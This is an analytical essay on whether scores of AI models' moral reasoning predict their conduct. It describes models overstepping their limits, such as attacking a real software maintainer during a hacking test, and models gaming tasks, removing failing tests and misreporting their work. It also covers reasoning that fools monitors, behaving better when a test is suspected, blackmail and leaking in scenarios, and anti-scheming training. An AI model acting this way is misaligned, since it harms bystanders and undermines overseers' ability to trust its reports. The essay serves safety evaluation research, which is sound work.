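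Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test might expose imitation by using a story that resembles a familiar dilemma but lacks the feature that made it one. For example, if the warden had already told the head teacher about his eyes, a model that still treated his privacy as a concern would be repeating a learned response. A confirmatory test might check for signs of competence, such as a verdict that changes when a relevant fact changes but not when an irrelevant one does. By that standard, the forum verdicts pass when the weather changes but do badly when the instructions are moved.

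Chiu and colleagues asked models to reason through 150 dilemmas using a given moral theory. The models averaged 65.9 with Kantian ethics, which starts from duties, and 64.8 with utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they do. Arguing almost equally well from either theory on request takes skill, but it doesn't reveal which theory, if any, guides what the models do.

Zhu and Lazar think much of the scepticism about models' moral reasoning goes too far. But they accept that a model could do well on structured dilemmas and still fail in a less structured setting, where it has to identify what matters.

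### What models condemn and what they do

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with their decisions in concrete scenarios. But those decisions are still only text. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier study, in which models never faced the consequences of their choices, and instead has twenty models carry out the tasks they pick. Its tests measure which tasks models prefer, not their moral values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of any gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask.

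*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) more clearly measures the gap between how models judge right and wrong and how they act. It records runs in which an agent seriously misbehaved, then has the same model judge that conduct separately.

| Model | Misaligned runs | Runs the model itself judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 23 | 96% |
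| GLM-5.1 | 20 | 95% |
| Grok 4.20 | 49 | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27 | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35 | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28 | 68% |

Together these nine models condemned 225 of their 263 misaligned runs, or 86%, so in most cases the model had done something it could recognise as wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs to condemn.

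A high percentage in the last column shows only that the model's moral judgment was sound when it acted as a judge, not that the model is worse than the others. Even that would be poorly supported if the models condemned their acceptable runs nearly as often. Judging is also easier than acting, because the judge sees the whole record and is asked a question that points to the ethical issue, while the agent is in the middle of a task.

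### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models can break into computer systems. The target was a practice network, but the models had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it attacked an uninvolved person who maintained a software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

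The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it sincerely believed this, its mistake was factual, and better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation in a simulation with no internet access. They started with the notes the model relied on about its earlier work, and added up to sixteen clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue its task in some runs, and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test in others.

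With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all sixteen, it went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. The added information corrected its answers but did not change its behavior. When the notes also included a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

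Five of the six other models in the comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued with an attack that they said would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

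The traces suggest that the models sometimes knew better and attacked anyway, but in other cases did not consider the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question about harm raises a consideration that was missing from the other runs. People, too, can fail to notice that a situation is a moral one.

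### Good principles in bad arguments

When Mythos 5 did say that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of invalid justification and counted them in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep in their projects.

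Another argument, found in 17% of the answers, was that a properly designed exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so this person could not be an outsider. The moral premise is correct, and a rubric might well give credit for it, since the model has recognised that attacking a bystander would be wrong. But the argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. The model therefore took the wrongness of attacking an outsider as a reason to continue, when it was a reason to stop.

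Every invalid justification the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore go ahead. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. The fact that all the invalid justifications favored the same conclusion is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the team knew the maintainer was real and may have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion. The comparison between models avoids this problem because the team used the same list for all of them.

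Such arguments can mislead a monitor as well as the model. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company found that its monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

### When reasons and conduct agreed

Not all the evidence points to a gap. AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which they could attack an outsider. When a run stopped short of a full attack, Järviniemi and colleagues looked in its trace for the main reason.

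| Model | Runs that reached a full attack attempt | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
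| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' stated reasons show some agreement with their behavior. The model that attacked most often was usually held back by obstacles, and four of the five models that mainly cited scope or harm attacked in 7% of runs or fewer. GPT-6 Astra is the large exception, but it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have seen no real victim. GPT-5.5 is the opposite exception. It never attempted a full attack, but its reasons suggest that it might if nothing blocked it. In that case, its reasoning traces would predict its future conduct better than its record does.

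When the reasons are coded as moral or practical, models that gave a larger share of moral reasons tended to attack less often, with a correlation of about −0.35. With only eight models, that could easily be chance. The reasons also come from the same runs as the attacks, so they are not a separate measurement. The newer Claude models more often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, which may account for some of their good behaviour.

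None of these studies correlates scores for the content of moral reasoning with separately measured conduct across many models. Chiu and colleagues scored only reasoning, and AISI observed conduct without scoring the quality of the moral reasoning on a common scale. A study could measure both, but comparing models would require a great many of them. With fourteen models, only a correlation above about 0.53 would be statistically significant. Detecting a correlation of 0.20, the human figure, would take nearly 200 models, and models from the same company are too alike to count as independent cases.

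A comparison within one model is more practical. AISI has full traces from 100 runs of Mythos 5 in these challenges, and the model attempted a full attack in more than half of them. Graders would have to stop reading each trace at the point where the model first turned its attention to an outsider, so that they didn't know how the run ended. They could score the considerations the model raised and how it weighed them, then check whether the model stopped more often in the higher-scoring runs.

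## How much could a reasoning score tell us about a model's alignment?

When a developer scores a model's reasoning traces before release, how much the score should change their view of the model depends partly on how common serious misconduct is, just as the weight a doctor gives a screening result depends partly on how common the disease is. Serious misconduct by AI agents seems to be uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe overstatement of success about as often. When UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 7% for Mythos Preview.

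### A thousand runs

In a hypothetical example, a model completes 1,000 tasks and acts against its developer's intentions in 20 of them. A judge scores the content of every reasoning trace and flags the runs with low scores, which include 60% of the misaligned runs and 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Other runs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
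| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 flagged runs are misaligned, or about 11%. The score still helps in choosing which traces to read, since 110 picked at random would include only about two misaligned runs. Of the 890 runs that pass, 8 (0.9%) are misaligned, compared with 2% of all runs. The correlation between flags and misalignment is 0.22, close to the correlation between moral reasoning and behaviour in people.

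Now suppose the reasoning in the misaligned runs reads as well as in the others, perhaps because the model can justify whatever it does. The judge then flags 10% of them too, or 2 of 20. The other 18 are among the 900 runs that pass, so 2% of the passing runs are misaligned, the same share as before scoring.

In general, if a share p of all runs is misaligned, and the score flags a share s of the misaligned runs and f of the rest, the share of misaligned runs among those that pass is

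p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

When s equals f, the formula reduces to p. The quality of the rubric and the agreement between judges affect the result only through s and f.

*AM-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence on how these two rates might differ. It grades an agent's conduct and reasoning with separate rubrics, and the reasoning grade depends mostly on whether the agent understood the situation and its consequences. Five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed partial reasoning more often than full reasoning when they misbehaved. A developer would hope for this pattern, but compliant responses also mixed full and partial reasoning, so treating a partial grade as a warning sign would produce many false alarms.

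False alarms are also a practical problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to look for sabotage by four models acting as research assistants. They checked some of the flagged runs by hand, and all of those were false alarms. They found no confirmed sabotage, and when the behaviour is absent, any flag is a false alarm, however good the grader is.

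Comparing models is harder still, because a small difference in writing style could hide a difference in behavior. In the example, the judge flags 11% of the model's runs. If another model misbehaved twice as often, in 4% of its runs, the judge would flag 12%. But if the first model wrote a little less clearly, so that the judge wrongly flagged 12% of its good runs instead of 10%, the judge would flag 13% of its runs overall, and the safer model would look worse.

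### What weakens a score

A score can't distinguish between models that all score about the same. Suppose it correlates with conduct at 0.5 among models of every kind, but a developer is choosing among recent models whose scores vary only a quarter as much. By the standard formula for a restricted range, the correlation among those models falls to about 0.14. This is a realistic worry because models' discussions vary little in measured quality. In *AM-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined full reasoning with aligned behaviour in 99.5% of scenarios, leaving almost no variation for a score to predict.

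A score can also look far better than it is if one judge grades both the reasoning and the conduct. In the first example, 8 misaligned runs passed because their reasoning was persuasive. If the same reasoning persuades the judge that the conduct was acceptable, the study will record only 12 misaligned runs, all of them flagged, and all 890 runs that passed will seem safe. UK AISI guarded against this kind of error in its work on cheating by testing an automated monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, and it treated the rates it found as lower bounds.

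The other problem arises when someone acts on the score. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even if a developer uses the score only to choose between finished models, the gain in conduct will usually be smaller than the gain in score. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates, the score correlates with good conduct at 0.20, and the developer releases the top scorer. That model will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its conduct will on average be only 0.5 standard deviations better (2.5 × 0.20).

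Changing the model to improve its score can make the score an even less reliable sign of alignment. Suppose the developer in the thousand-run example keeps adjusting the model until the judge flags no traces. The model now behaves well in 3 of the 12 misaligned runs that the judge used to flag. In the other 9, it behaves as before but gives better reasons. With the 8 misaligned runs that always passed, that leaves 17. The pass rate has risen from 89% to 100%, while misconduct has only fallen from 2% to 1.7%. Although the model has improved slightly, a run that passes is now almost twice as likely to be misaligned as before (1.7% against 0.9%).

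Training a model against grades of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Other parts of training also matter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give models more control over what they write in their traces, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. From these results, the study concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces, although control and unwritten reasoning are both imperfect signs of how easy a model is to monitor.

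### Training models to reason about rules

Developers also try to improve conduct by teaching models to reason about rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the best-known method, which OpenAI used for its first reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it the relevant safety rules along with each request, and collect traces that refer to the rules.
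3. Remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the filtered traces and answers, so that it learns the rules and how to apply them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the rules supplies the reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted harmful requests better and refused harmless ones less often than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. However, o1 differed from those models in many other ways, and the tests covered its answers to requests, not its actions as an agent.

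In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They used 26 evaluations unlike the training data to compare the models' conduct before and after training.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After |
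|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These are large reductions, but the traces often contained remarks that the situation might be an alignment test. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that covert actions became rarer with this awareness and more common without it, so they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

The method also did well in a later paper, *SIGMA* (2026), which compared several kinds of training using scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. The table shows how often the model did these things. Constitutional AI is an older method that uses written principles to grade training answers without teaching the model the text of the principles.

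| Training | Blackmail | Leaking | Murder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 92.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| Constitutional AI | 22.3% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Deliberative alignment | 30.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| SIGMA's own method | 9.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

Deliberative alignment almost eliminated two of the behaviours, but the model still blackmailed someone in 30% of runs, so learning to reason about rules changed its conduct unevenly. Predicting how often it would blackmail from how often it leaked would have given a badly wrong answer.

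These experiments are better evidence that training can change a model's behaviour than that a reasoning score can predict it. This training changes both the model's behaviour and the wording of its reasoning traces, and one change need not cause the other. It also makes a trace that cites the rules weaker evidence of alignment, since every model trained this way has learned to write one.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style but still complied with some harmful requests, and the traces for those failures generally still contained reasoning. The failures were partly random. For a large share of the requests that a model got wrong, it gave a safe answer in more than half of eight attempts.

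Pathmanathan and Huang picked safer answers by comparing each trained model's internal state with its state before training. Unsafe answers tended to be closer to the old state. Choosing the answer least similar to the old state, out of eight, reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat in mathematics and general knowledge. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident made attacks succeed more often. They didn't test whether a judge could have picked the safe answers from the text. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow their own reasoning more consistently.

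*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to principles that a developer supplies when using the model. The model learns to revise its answers using a set of principles, and it is rewarded when LLM judges rate the revision above the original. The tests use principles and subjects that weren't in its training, which is a good check on whether the skill carries over. But an LLM judge again does much of the grading, so a better result may partly mean that the model has learned to write answers that LLM judges rate highly.

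### Models that suspect a test

Schoen and colleagues' difficulty has grown since 2025. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, and several UK AISI investigations have measured how often models write about it. Souly and colleagues counted any mention of a possible test, while Järviniemi and colleagues and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counted only suspicions of an alignment test.

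| Model | What UK AISI counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, preview | Any mention of a test | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Any mention of a test | 36.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspicion of an alignment test | 2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Suspicion of an alignment test | 96% |

The tasks also differed, so the rows don't form a clean trend. But if a model considers that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, its developer has very few chances to see how it behaves when it doesn't consider this.

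A trace that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned a test of alignment, compared with 2% of its traces. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a wider gap in UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A model may be able to identify a test when asked without having thought about it during the task, so the gap doesn't prove concealment.

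Anthropic has tried to get around this by looking inside the model. Its investigators use interpretability tools to judge whether a model privately treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

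*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured this effect directly. Models received a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with or without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment, but an effect this large would make Fable 5.2's good conduct in a recognisable test almost useless as evidence of its alignment.

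Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's objective did. Stating the right objective and stating a wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly, so test results may depend on what a model thinks the examiners want.

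Models' reasoning also changes when they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), adding one sentence that announced an alignment test made every model less warlike, across 13 developer families. It also changed how the models' judgments depended on the circumstances of each case. A reasoning score from a recognisable test may therefore describe a way of weighing considerations that the model doesn't use elsewhere.

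A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can act identically, in every test, to one that behaves well everywhere. No number of tests will then distinguish them by their behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument formally and notes that it applies whether the model changes its behaviour strategically or through an accident of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a practical consequence, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

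### What a reader can still catch

Reasoning traces are still useful, and the best argument for scoring them is that this can help catch misaligned models, more than that it can show a model is aligned. For example, a model may write that it will lie to a user to get control of the user's computer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a similar example to explain what monitors need. If a harmful action requires reasoning, and the trace contains that reasoning in readable form, a reader can catch it. The paper therefore proposes grading traces on legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning the answer needed). It keeps both separate from faithfulness.

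A judge that looks only for stated bad intent would miss many misaligned runs but raise few false alarms. Suppose that in the invented thousand runs it flags 4 of the 20 misaligned runs and 1 of the other 980. Four of its five flags are right, compared with about one in nine for the broader score, so a developer could sensibly act on a flag. A pass would give them almost no reassurance, because 16 of the 995 runs that pass are misaligned, or 1.6%, compared with 2% of all the runs.

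Traces can also show where things went wrong. In one of Zhang's sessions, a coding agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but its trace recorded that it had removed one because it was failing. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests but did so anyway. A rubric that rewards moral awareness would give those traces a higher score, but a reader who compares them with the agents' actions learns that the agents knew the rule they broke. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that they can't verify what the models wrote, but say that without the traces they couldn't have understood the AISI incident at all.

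A record of good conduct is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, partly because a model can hold back for reasons such as practical obstacles, as GPT-5.5 did. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out no full attacks in 300 simulated hacking runs, but even if those runs were independent, its true rate of full attacks could be as high as about 1%.

### Validating a score

To test whether a reasoning score predicts alignment, researchers would have to choose and publish the rubric, the judge and the threshold for a flag before seeing how the models behave. Otherwise they could try twenty rubrics and report only the one that happened to match the behavior.

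They would then measure conduct without using the judge or the trace. Records of which files an agent changed, which messages it sent and which permissions it used are harder for the agent to distort than the judgment of an LLM reading the agent's own account. The conduct should also come from situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test, most obviously real use. Hsu and Arnesen already compare test results with real use, and could add a reasoning score. Developers would need to protect users' privacy and stop harmful actions as they occurred.

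Simulations could supplement real use if they were realistic enough. Souly and colleagues reran tasks from their own staff's coding sessions in a simulator. The best of their models could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Scenarios that offered a chance of sabotage were easier to recognise as simulations, partly because the task itself was suspicious.

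Another difficulty, described by Yeadon and colleagues, is that models rarely misbehave on demand, and flaws that researchers plant may not resemble the ones models produce. The study would therefore need many ordinary runs. With 20 misaligned runs, a detection rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing that to 10 points either way would take about 92 misaligned runs, or 4,600 runs in total if the model misbehaved in 2% of them. If the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, behaved perfectly in those, and misbehaved in 2% of the rest, collecting even 20 misaligned runs would take about 25,000 runs.

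The study should also cover as many models as possible, from different companies, because a score that works for one model family may fail for another. Researchers could estimate s and f separately for each model and see how much the estimates vary. They should repeat the measurement after each further round of training.

The score would then have to improve on the simplest alternative, which is to predict a model's later conduct from its conduct in tests. Suppose test conduct correlates with later conduct at 0.6, accounting for 36% of its variation, and the reasoning score correlates with later conduct at 0.3. If the score and test conduct correlate at 0.5, using both still accounts for only 36%, because the score adds nothing to the prediction from test conduct. If they correlate at 0.1, using both accounts for about 42%. A score with a weaker correlation that picks up something the behavioural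 tests miss would therefore be more useful to a developer than one with a stronger correlation that mostly duplicates them.
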